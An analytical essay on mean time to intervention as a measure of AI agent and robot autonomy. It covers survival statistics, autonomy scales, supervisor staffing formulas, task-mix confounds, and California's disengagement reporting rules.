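The longest run finished without an intervention, so the curve never reaches zero and can't give an overall mean. It can give a mean up to a time limit, which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time. The area under the curve up to 120 minutes is 67 minutes, so a run would average 67 minutes without an intervention in its first two hours of work.

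Researchers already apply these methods to agents, though not to interventions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses them to study when agents end an episode by making a "claim". It measures time in steps, treats agents that made no claim by step 20 as censored, and reports both Kaplan-Meier curves and restricted means. The same analysis would work on a log of interventions.

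### What no interventions can prove

If an agent runs for 30 hours and nobody intervenes, the usual calculation of the mean divides by zero. Reliability Analytics Corporation notes that a test without failures allows only a lower limit, so it would be wrong to report the mean as either 30 hours or infinite.

If interventions occur at a constant rate and the true mean is m hours, the chance of going 30 hours without one is e^(−30/m). For a mean of 10 hours, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and it is lower for any shorter mean. So a 30-hour run without an intervention is only enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the mean is above about 10 hours.

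As a rule of thumb, the lower limit on the mean is a third of the time without an intervention. To claim a mean of more than 100 hours on this basis, a seller needs about 300 hours in which someone was paying attention throughout and nobody stepped in.

### When the rate changes during a run

All of this except the Kaplan-Meier curve assumes a constant rate, meaning that an intervention is as likely in the next minute whether the agent has just started or has been working for three hours. That assumption is doubtful. An early mistake can spoil the work built on it, raising the rate as the task goes on. Or the rate may be highest near the start, because a misunderstood request often becomes obvious quickly. Baumann and colleagues also observed that users tend to interrupt when the agent presents its plan.

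The intervention rate can also fall as runs go on because hard jobs drop out of the sample, even if the agent isn't becoming more reliable. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are hard, with an intervention every 30 minutes on average, and half are easy, with one every 300 minutes. Within each job, the rate is constant. When the runs begin, the combined rate is one intervention per 55 minutes. After an hour, most of the hard jobs have had an intervention and left the sample, so the rate among the remaining runs is one per 132 minutes. After two hours, it is one per 242 minutes.

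Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. METR's time horizon would then be the agent's half-life, and an agent that had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% could manage tasks only about a third as long. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

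*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion can't establish it. A curve of success against task length could look the same whether the risk within each task is falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these possibilities. If an agent succeeds every time on some tasks and fails every time on others of the same length, the tasks differ in difficulty, and this can explain much of the apparent decline in risk.

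When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that risk rises within a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that repeated runs are independent. A rising risk could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Finally, the analysis covers failures rather than interventions, and people may not notice a failure or act on it.

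A rough check on a log of interventions is to compare the early part of the runs with the late part. In the ten-run example, the agent operated for a total of 205 minutes in the first half hour of its runs and needed three interventions, or one per 68 minutes. After the first half hour, it operated for 190 minutes and needed one. This is only weak evidence that the rate fell, because a split at least this favourable to the later period would occur about a third of the time if the rate were constant.

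Extrapolating from short runs to long ones is risky. If the intervention rate stays constant during a run, ten one-hour runs provide as much evidence about it as one ten-hour run. But if the rate rises as the run goes on, a team that has only observed one-hour runs has no evidence about how often its agent will need intervention in the seventh hour.

### How long agents' turns last

The best data on how long agents work cover turns, not intervals between interventions, and turn lengths are very skewed. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic's researchers suggest that rapid growth in users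 may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Turns don't end at a constant rate. If they did, a median of 45 seconds would imply a 99.9th percentile of about ten times that, or seven and a half minutes. At its peak, the actual 99.9th percentile was at least six times as high as this estimate. Most turns are brief exchanges, and a small number are long jobs of a different kind. It is defensible to summarize the same data as agents working for 45 seconds or as agents now working for 45 minutes, which is a good reason to report more than one percentile.

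Other researchers have found similarly skewed distributions.

| Source | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | – | – | Over 45 minutes at peak | – |
| Baumann and colleagues (Claude Code only) | 20 seconds | Under 1.5 minutes | – | 55 minutes | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes | – | 4.3 minutes |
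| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | – | 27 minutes | 94 minutes | – |

In the University of Washington trace, one request in a hundred took about 44 minutes or more. In Anthropic's data, only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. The university's team has since added data up to July 2026, and the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives a median of 26 seconds and a mean of 3.7 minutes for the enlarged trace. Both are lower than before, but the contributors may have changed as well as the agents.

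The sources differ in what they time, as well as in their users and tasks. For Anthropic, a turn ends when the agent asks a question. In the trace, a request runs from the user's message to the agent's final response before the next request, according to SyFI Trace Atlas, an earlier version of the site. That includes any time the agent spends waiting for an answer to a question it asked through a tool, or for permission to run a command. A request can therefore contain several interventions and still look like one long stretch of independent work.

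Jellyfish Research defines a turn as a stretch of minutes in which the program was active, bounded by human input. Its formula subtracts the start from the end and adds one minute, so the median of 1 minute is the lowest value possible. The chart labels these percentiles as session durations, although the method describes turns. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether a user is interrupting a run or adding context.

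To turn any of these figures into a mean time to intervention, an analyst needs the mean turn and the share of turns that end in an intervention, since most turns simply end when the agent finishes:

mean time to intervention = mean turn duration / share of turns with an intervention

Using the median turn length in place of the mean can greatly understate the mean time to intervention. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, dividing the median turn of 20 seconds by the interruption rate of 4.5% gives about 7 minutes. The mean turn across all the agents in their data was 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test code and 6.3 minutes for requests to write it, which would give 78 and 140 minutes. These two results are rough because the means cover more agents than the interruption rate does, but both are more than ten times as long as the result based on the median.

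## How the metric is used to rank autonomy

The most direct way to rank agents by mean time to intervention is to divide the range of times into bands and treat each band as a level of autonomy. Robotics researchers have proposed a scale of this kind for farm robots, and a software company has applied a similar one to coding agents.

### Scales built on the interval

The farm-robot scale comes from Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell, according to No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy*. They wanted buyers to be able to judge a robot by how much attention it needs, whatever technology it uses. Chowdhary and Soman co-founded EarthSense, a farm-robot company.

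| Level | What the scale requires | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person keeps the robot in sight | About 5 minutes |
| 2 | A person stays in the field but can do other work nearby | About an hour |
| 3 | One person oversees several robots | Up to 8 hours |
| 4 | Nobody needs to be in the field | Up to 3 days |
| 5 | Robots learn from experience and from each other | More than 3 days |

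A GPS-guided tractor is at level 1. Each further level, up to level 4, makes the mean time to intervention roughly ten times as long, which is enough to change how a farm uses its staff. At level 2, one person can probably watch only one or two robots, but at level 3, running a fleet starts to make sense.

The interval depends on more than the robot's skill. A level 3 robot can cope with unusual situations for days, but someone may still have to swap its battery. Level 4 requires base stations where robots can get new batteries by themselves, so a farm could move a robot up the scale partly by installing equipment. Level 5 adds a requirement to learn, which is not necessarily connected with time. A slide presentation by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, gives the same times for levels 1 to 4 but none for level 5.

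Weichel's scale for coding agents runs from seconds to days. In March 2025, he placed existing agents between seconds and minutes and named three obstacles to longer intervals. Agents needed secure environments, which his firm sells, where they could run commands without approval. They also needed the background that a human colleague would have, such as design documents and customer calls, and engineers needed better tools for supervising several agents at once. He did not list the model's intelligence as an obstacle, so if he was right, a company could move its agents far up the scale without changing the model.

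### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role, and does not use time to define them. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

| Level | Role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
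| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers, such as a missing password, and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs, and can only shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer, to show that the level is a design choice. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4, it makes those decisions itself but asks for a key to use an analysis tool. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

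Ranking agents by interval can give a different order from these levels. A level 4 agent that needs a login every ten minutes has a shorter interval than a level 3 agent that consults its user once an hour, even though the level 4 user has less say in the work. At level 5, a long interval is partly due to the design, since the user can intervene only by ending the run.

Feng and colleagues also suggest testing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, the evaluators repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent passes. Its level depends on the least help it needed to pass. An agent therefore gets credit for independence only if its work meets a set standard, which is not true of a raw mean time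 to intervention. The test can take a lot of work, since an agent may have to attempt the same tasks five times.

An outside body could use the results to issue an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool, because a new tool can change which situations require the user's involvement.

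### Widening an agent's permissions

A team can use its record of interventions to decide when an agent no longer needs approval for some actions. Dropping these approvals saves people time. Weichel calls people who must approve every command a bottleneck, and Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval of every action because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

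The mean time to intervention is too coarse for deciding which actions an agent may take without approval. It is more useful to record how often people refuse each kind of action. If a reviewer has read 300 proposed file edits and refused none, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below about 1%, provided that future edits resemble past ones. This is evidence for approving file edits automatically, but it is little help in deciding whether to let the agent delete a database.

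Dangerous actions are usually too rare to affect the mean. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent with that mix, even a very long interval between interventions mostly reflects reversible actions.

The team also can't use the interval to confirm afterwards that it made the right decision, because removing approvals lengthens the interval even if the change was a mistake. Instead, the team has to check whether corrections and repairs become more frequent or more serious for the actions it no longer reviews.

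### How many agents one person can supervise

Managers can also use the interval to plan staffing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the fan-out formula from robotics in a form that is easy to apply:

number of agents = time alone / handling time + 1

If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. While one agent works alone, the supervisor has just enough time to spend 5 minutes on each of the other six.

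This leaves the supervisor no time to rest or think. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that limit would cut the number in this example from seven to four.

Queues reduce the number further because more than one agent can need help at once. If the times are exponentially distributed with the same averages, then in a standard queueing model each of the seven agents waits an average of about 8 minutes for the supervisor. On average, fewer than five agents are working at any moment, instead of six. With four agents, the average wait is under 3 minutes.

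Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

number of agents = time alone / (handling time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 5 minutes would reduce the answer from seven to four. Waiting time includes queues and the time before the supervisor notices that an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice problems. The prediction fell by 36% even in a highly automated version, where queues should have been less of a problem because operators dealt only with exceptions. The revised formula still gives an upper limit, and Cummings and Mitchell did not intend it to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

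Software developers face similar problems. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran between two and four, and eight usually ran three. They often found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One person returned to a session and couldn't remember what they had told the agent to do.

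Switching to an agent includes remembering what it was doing. If that takes 3 minutes before each 5-minute interaction, the formula gives 30/8 + 1 = 4.75, or four whole agents. The formula also assumes that the agents' work is independent. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Better tools can let a person supervise more agents without any change to the agents themselves. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

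Supervisors and agents can also reduce the harm from queues by choosing better when to ask and whom to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent can look for missing information itself, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In this model, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so the person can't rank the agents one by one. On simulated cases, a method that considers how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agents know their chances of finding the information themselves.

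The supervisor's beliefs affect the number too. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split time alone into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can manage, and that the overestimate grows with the gap between those two times. If an agent could work alone for 30 minutes but its supervisor checks on it every 10, the simple formula gives three agents instead of seven.

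A longer interval doesn't always let one person supervise more agents, because each agent may also need more of that person's time. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could work alone for a long time if its user described the task in formal logic, but writing the description could take so much effort that the robot would need more attention overall. Similarly, an agent that works for an hour but needs 20 minutes of instructions and checking has twice the interval of the agent in the first example, yet one person can supervise only 60/20 + 1 = 4 such agents.

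In data on actual use, the numbers of agents are well below seven. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Neither figure shows how many agents people can supervise well, because some users have only one job to delegate and agents can run overnight unsupervised.

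### From a longer interval to a better system

People who use the metric to rank agents rely, usually without saying so, on an argument with three steps:

1. A longer interval shows that the agent needs less help.
2. An agent that needs less help is more autonomous.
3. A more autonomous agent is better.

The first step can fail if nobody notices the agent's mistakes, or if one agent gets easier work or a more patient user than another. Later sections cover these problems. The other two steps are doubtful even when the interval accurately reflects how much help an agent needs.

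Ranking an agent as more autonomous because it needs less help conflates capability, permission and exercised autonomy. Capability is what the agent can do without help, permission is what it may do without asking, and exercised autonomy is what it actually does on its own. A bank might require approval for every command an agent runs. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, the agent is more capable and needs less help, but its exercised autonomy barely changes because it still has to stop before every command.

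Anthropic believes that this gap between capability and exercised autonomy is common, and calls it a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, the length would have risen sharply at each release. The steady growth suggests that users' trust, more ambitious tasks or product improvements also played a part. This evidence isn't conclusive, because growth would also look steady if users switched to new models gradually.

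Exercised autonomy can also be high on tasks where an agent probably needs more help. On Anthropic's API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Both explanations could hold even if agents are no more reliable on complex tasks.

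Staffing can also change exercised autonomy. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are busy, OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to people. If the company raised the thresholds on a busy evening, the agents would work longer between interventions without being any more capable.

Whether more autonomy makes a system better depends on its purpose. Feng and colleagues write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". They point out that someone learning a language may not want an agent to do all the translation, and that high-stakes work suits more user involvement. They also accept that some tasks may be so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse, so a more autonomous agent would be better.

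An agent can also be highly autonomous because its job is easy. Anthropic rated automated monitoring of whether a system was working among the most autonomous groups of actions, scoring it 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A program that checks a server every few minutes could run for months without help, but that wouldn't make it a better agent than one that redesigns the server's software and consults an engineer twice a day.

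In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. For example, an agent buying parts might not know the longest acceptable delivery time. It could ask at once and compare prices until the manager replies, or it could search old orders for an hour, find nothing, and then ask. Searching first gives a longer time to the first intervention but may delay the purchase.

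### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

The best evidence that longer intervals between interventions go together with better work comes from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If the average session length stayed the same, the mean time to intervention rose by 64%.

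This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the interval is a reliable measure of quality. The number of interventions is an average over all sessions, whereas the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded. A doubling of the success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The models and the product changed during those months, and the staff gained experience, so the figures can't show what caused either trend. Interventions would also have dropped if the staff had become less careful. We have reason to think the drop reflects better work only because Anthropic measured success separately.

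In a September 2026 report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in its research organisation over the previous six months. The report sorts tasks by how long an experienced person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, as measured by an AI classifier that OpenAI applied to tasks whose outcome could be established.

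Ranking agents by interval would count these interventions against them even though the tasks succeeded, and would favour an agent that worked for just as long without help and failed. The share can't be converted into a mean time to intervention, because it doesn't show how many interventions each task needed or how long the agents ran. OpenAI also says that its agents have reached the level of a "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. An agent can therefore reach that goal while people still steer its work.

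### METR's time horizon measures something else

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, but it is easy to mistake for a mean time to intervention because both are in hours and both appear in discussions of autonomy. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. This figure does not mean that the model can work for 16 hours before someone has to step in.

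METR's tests also have no user who could approve, correct or stop the agent, and mistakes have no consequences outside the test. The horizon therefore measures capability in ideal conditions, not how autonomously an agent works in practice. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could have a mean time to intervention of one minute if a company required approval for every command. The server monitor could run for months between interventions even if its horizon were only a few minutes.

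The 50% success rate is another difference. An agent attempting tasks at the limit of its horizon fails half of them, so its user would have good reason to step in often.

OpenAI's range of 4 to 8 hours is also an estimate of human working time, so it is more comparable to METR's figure than to an interval from a log. Tasks of that length fall well within METR's horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI's researchers intervened in more than half of those that succeeded. The two results are compatible because they cover different models and different tasks, and because a researcher may step in to save time or change direction even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

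## Why two systems' figures are hard to compare

An agent can have a longer mean time to intervention than another agent even though it needs help more often on every kind of work. This can happen when the two have different task mixes, meaning different shares of easy, hard, routine and risky work.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy work | 40 hours, 1 intervention | 160 hours, 8 interventions |
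| Hard work | 160 hours, 40 interventions | 40 hours, 20 interventions |
| Mean time to intervention, easy work | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Mean time to intervention, hard work | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Mean time to intervention, all work | 200/41 = 4.9 hours | 200/28 = 7.1 hours |

Agent A works twice as long as agent B between interventions on both easy and hard work. Yet B's overall interval is 46% longer than A's, because B spent 80% of its time on easy work and A spent only 20%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Good management can cause it, since a firm that knows A is the better agent will probably give it the harder jobs.

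The type of task appears to affect how often people get involved. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that users also interrupted it more. In a study by Huq and colleagues, the same 20 people used the same web agent on two kinds of task. They performed an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps (18%) on the ten assigned tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 (13%) on tasks they chose themselves. The exact percentages are doubtful, because the paper's totals for all tasks imply that people performed about 35% of the steps.

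### Reweighting to the same task mix

An analyst can estimate what interval each agent would have had if both had done the same mix of work. This means averaging each agent's intervention rates, with the same shares of easy and hard work for both, and then converting the result back into a time:

reweighted mean = 1 / (easy share × easy rate + hard share × hard rate)

With equal hours of each kind, the results are:

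A: 1 / (0.5 × 1/40 + 0.5 × 1/4) = 7.3 hours

B: 1 / (0.5 × 1/20 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 3.6 hours

A's interval is now twice B's, as it was on each kind of work. Averaging the times directly would be a mistake. The average of 40 hours and 4 hours is 22 hours, but A would reach that figure only if it spent ten times as long on easy work as on hard work.

In this example A wins whenever both agents are measured on the same mix of work, but often the choice of mix decides the ranking. Suppose agent C averages 100 hours between interventions on easy work and 3 hours on hard work. With equal hours of each, A averages 7.3 hours and C averages 5.8. If 90% of the hours are easy, C averages 23.6 hours and A averages 21.1. A buyer should therefore use the proportions of easy and hard work in their own workload, which may be very different from the seller's.

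Reweighting can't make up for a lack of data. A's 40-hour interval on easy work is based on a single intervention, and one more would have cut it to 20 hours, the same as B's. If an agent has never done some kind of work, it has no intervention rate for that work, so its results can't be reweighted to include it.

Jobs in the same category can also differ in difficulty. If managers give A the hardest jobs in the "hard" category, A will still look worse than it is. The labels may even depend on the agent's performance. Suppose staff relabel jobs as hard after the agent needs help with them, which moves 8 hours and 4 interventions of B's work from easy to hard. B's interval on easy work rises from 20 hours to 38, while its interval on hard work stays at 2. Staff should label jobs before the agent starts. Assigning jobs to the two agents at random is better still, because it balances differences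 in difficulty that nobody recorded.

### Experienced users and default settings

Even on identical work, the interval depends on who is using the agent. In Anthropic's data, experienced users used automatic approval in over 40% of sessions and interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 20% and 5% for newer users. For example, two teams might use the same agent on the same work, with each run lasting 4 minutes and including ten actions that need approval unless the user has switched on automatic approval.

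| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per run, on average | 8 | 6 |
| Interruptions per run, on average | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mean time between interruptions | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Mean time between interventions of either kind | 30 seconds | 39 seconds |

The experienced team's interval is 44% shorter if we count only interruptions, and 32% longer if we also count approvals. The agent causes neither difference. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

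Experience may not be the whole cause. These data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised agents differently from the start.

New users can also change a product's average. Suppose experienced users account for half of all turns, and their share then falls to a quarter as new users join. The overall interruption rate falls from 7% to 6%, and the mean time between interruptions rises by 17%, even though nobody has changed how they work.

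Default settings affect the comparison too. Anthropic notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing Claude Code's manual default to suit their preferences. If a competitor sold the same model with automatic approval on by default, its users would approve fewer actions by hand from the first day.

Two versions of a web agent built by Huq and colleagues show how much a product can change the user's role without changing the agent. The original, CowPilot, highlights each action it proposes, and the user has to keep watching in case they want to step in. PlowPilot uses the same agent but adds a model that predicts when the user is likely to intervene, and prompts them only at those moments. Sixteen people rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than the participants in the original study had rated CowPilot. The researchers did not report how the change affected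 the time between interventions, but a firm that counts prompts would expect a longer interval from PlowPilot.

### How supervisors differ

CowCorpus, the data set that Huq and colleagues collected with CowPilot, is the source of the four supervision styles mentioned earlier. The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many of the steps they took, how late in the task they acted, and whether they gave control back. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 people into four groups:

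- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and traded control with the agent.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently gave control back.
- "Hands-off" users let the agent do most tasks from start to finish.

In the paper, the hands-on group had 37 intervention steps out of 296, or one in 8, and the takeover group had 11 out of 131, or about one in 12. The researchers left the hands-off group out of their prediction experiments because its data contained no interventions. A firm that tested this agent only with hands-off users would have no mean time to intervention to report, and might conclude that the agent needed no help.

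The four groups are less certain than the differences between individuals, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, and it would have found four in almost any data. The participants were all between 20 and 30 years old, and the tasks took only a minute or two. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some of the agent's worst runs.

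*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) controlled the robot's behaviour more tightly by showing 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each recording the robot eventually got stuck. Participants could step in once by marking a point on the map for it to go to, and the recording then stopped. Everyone saw the same behaviour up to that moment, so differences in timing came from the people and not from the robot.

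The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. The researchers suggest that people who know the robot give it more time to solve a problem itself. If so, the same robot would have a shorter time to intervention with novices.

The choice of tunnel affected timing more than expertise did (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.10), so task mix mattered here as well. The statistical test appears to treat each person's four missions as independent, but someone who is impatient in one tunnel is likely to be impatient in the next, so the result for expertise is less certain than its reported significance suggests. Each mission also allowed only one intervention, so the study can't show whether novices would intervene more often over a long shift.

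Experience seems to have opposite effects in the two settings, since experienced robot operators waited longer to intervene while experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often. One likely reason is that new Claude Code users could control the agent through approvals, which the robot's novices could not do. An analyst therefore can't apply the same correction for experience to every product. Having the same people supervise both agents, in random order, is more reliable.

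### One delivery vehicle in San Diego

Self-driving cars have a longer public record of these comparisons than software agents do. One useful case is a small electric mail-delivery vehicle at the University of California, San Diego, whose test conditions Paz and colleagues described in detail. In the summer and autumn of 2019, it made 24 round trips from the mail centre to one college and 29 to another. An onboard device recorded each switch between autonomous and manual driving, and a second team member took notes. The same safety driver made every intervention, which removed differences between supervisors but made the result depend on one person's judgement.

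| | Mean time between interventions | Mean distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 114 seconds | 414 metres |
| Autumn | 84 seconds | 283 metres |
| Both | 106 seconds | 380 metres |

The vehicle drove itself for 6.9 hours and 89.9 kilometres, so the driver must have intervened about 235 times, and drove for an average of 12 seconds each time.

From summer to autumn, the interval fell by 26% in time and 32% in distance. Distance fell more because the vehicle moved more slowly in the autumn. Paz and colleagues attribute the change to busier roads and paths as students moved in and started classes, but they did not separate this from any effect of software updates. Someone who compared this vehicle in autumn with a rival in summer could mistake the effect of busier roads for worse software.

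The route also had a large effect. On the way to the first college, the vehicle had to pass between metal bollards with about 11 centimetres to spare on each side, and the driver often took over there. If that happened twice on each of the 24 trips, the bollards caused 48 interventions, and a route without them would have given a mean of about 133 seconds instead of 106.

The two routes also had different mixes of road types. Alleys, pedestrian walkways and other places without marked lanes made up 22% of the first route and 58% of the second. Paz and colleagues recommend comparing vehicles separately on each type of road, which would allow the reweighting described above. However, they split their own published intervals only by season.

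### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report every "disengagement" each year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless vehicles, the definition covered cases where safety required switching the mode off. Companies also had to report the cause of each disengagement, who initiated it and the type of road.

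The rule required companies to report the miles each vehicle drove autonomously each month, but not the hours, so readers could calculate miles per disengagement but not mean time to disengagement. They also couldn't adjust the figures for road type, because companies gave it for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. A report might show ten disengagements on city streets and two on freeways without showing whether the car had driven mostly in the city. Paz and colleagues complained more broadly that most public reports lacked the time and distance information needed for a fair comparison.

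The reports also left out much of the remote help that driverless cars received. A remote assistant gives a car guidance but doesn't drive it, so the car can get help without leaving autonomous mode. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for its proposed new rules said that companies did not have to report cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue. Remote assistants resolved many of these stops. A car that requested guidance every ten minutes could have had no disengagements, just as a coding agent can have no interruptions if its user spends the day answering its questions.

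In addition, the duty to report covered only testing, so a company's reports left out its cars once they moved into commercial deployment, when they might have been most capable. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended the duty to deployed vehicles.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies argued that reporting routine deactivations was burdensome and drew attention away from real safety risks. Reporting also gives companies an incentive to discourage takeovers, because a company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars are no worse and its tests are safer.

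The DMV's account suggests that companies may not have counted the same events. In its final statement, the DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text required either a failure or a safety reason. One company could have reported a driver's cautious takeover while another left out an identical one, and both could have defended their reading.

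The best argument for publishing disengagements is that the alternatives are slow. Paz and colleagues cite research estimating that self-driving cars would need tens to hundreds of years of driving to demonstrate that they reliably avoid deaths and injuries. Disengagements are common enough to show changes within months, and the descriptions of their causes can be informative even when the totals aren't comparable. The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would still have required companies applying for driverless permits to list the previous year's disengagements, with causes and remedies. Paz and colleagues wanted the reports to include data on time, distance and road type, and planned to release their own data and a public tool for the calculation.

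The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026) announced rules that replace disengagement reporting with other measures. The DMV wrote in its final statement that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes how they must also report hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it.

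The new measure should be less sensitive to cautious drivers, but it still has gaps. If a car misjudges a cyclist while all its systems are working as designed, the company may decide that there was no malfunction and that it need not report the driver's takeover. A stop that a remote assistant resolves with advice alone also appears not to count as an immobilization. The old and new reports count different events, so nobody can use them to tell whether a company's cars improved between 2025 and 2027.

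### When a typing error counts as much as a disaster

Even if two agents have the same task mix, users and settings, comparing their mean times to intervention can be misleading, because the measure ignores how serious each error was. Suppose agents D and E each work for 100 hours. People step in ten times with D, nine times to correct a typing error and once to stop it from deleting the customer database. They step in 20 times with E, always to correct a typing error. D has a mean time to intervention of 10 hours and E has 5, so D ranks higher, although most firms would rather have E.

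One response is to weight each intervention by severity. If stopping the deletion counts as much as 100 typing errors, D scores 109 and E scores 20, so E is clearly better. But if it counts as only five, D scores 14 and ranks first again. The ranking changes at a weight of 11, and a firm with good backups might reasonably choose a much lower weight than a firm with none.

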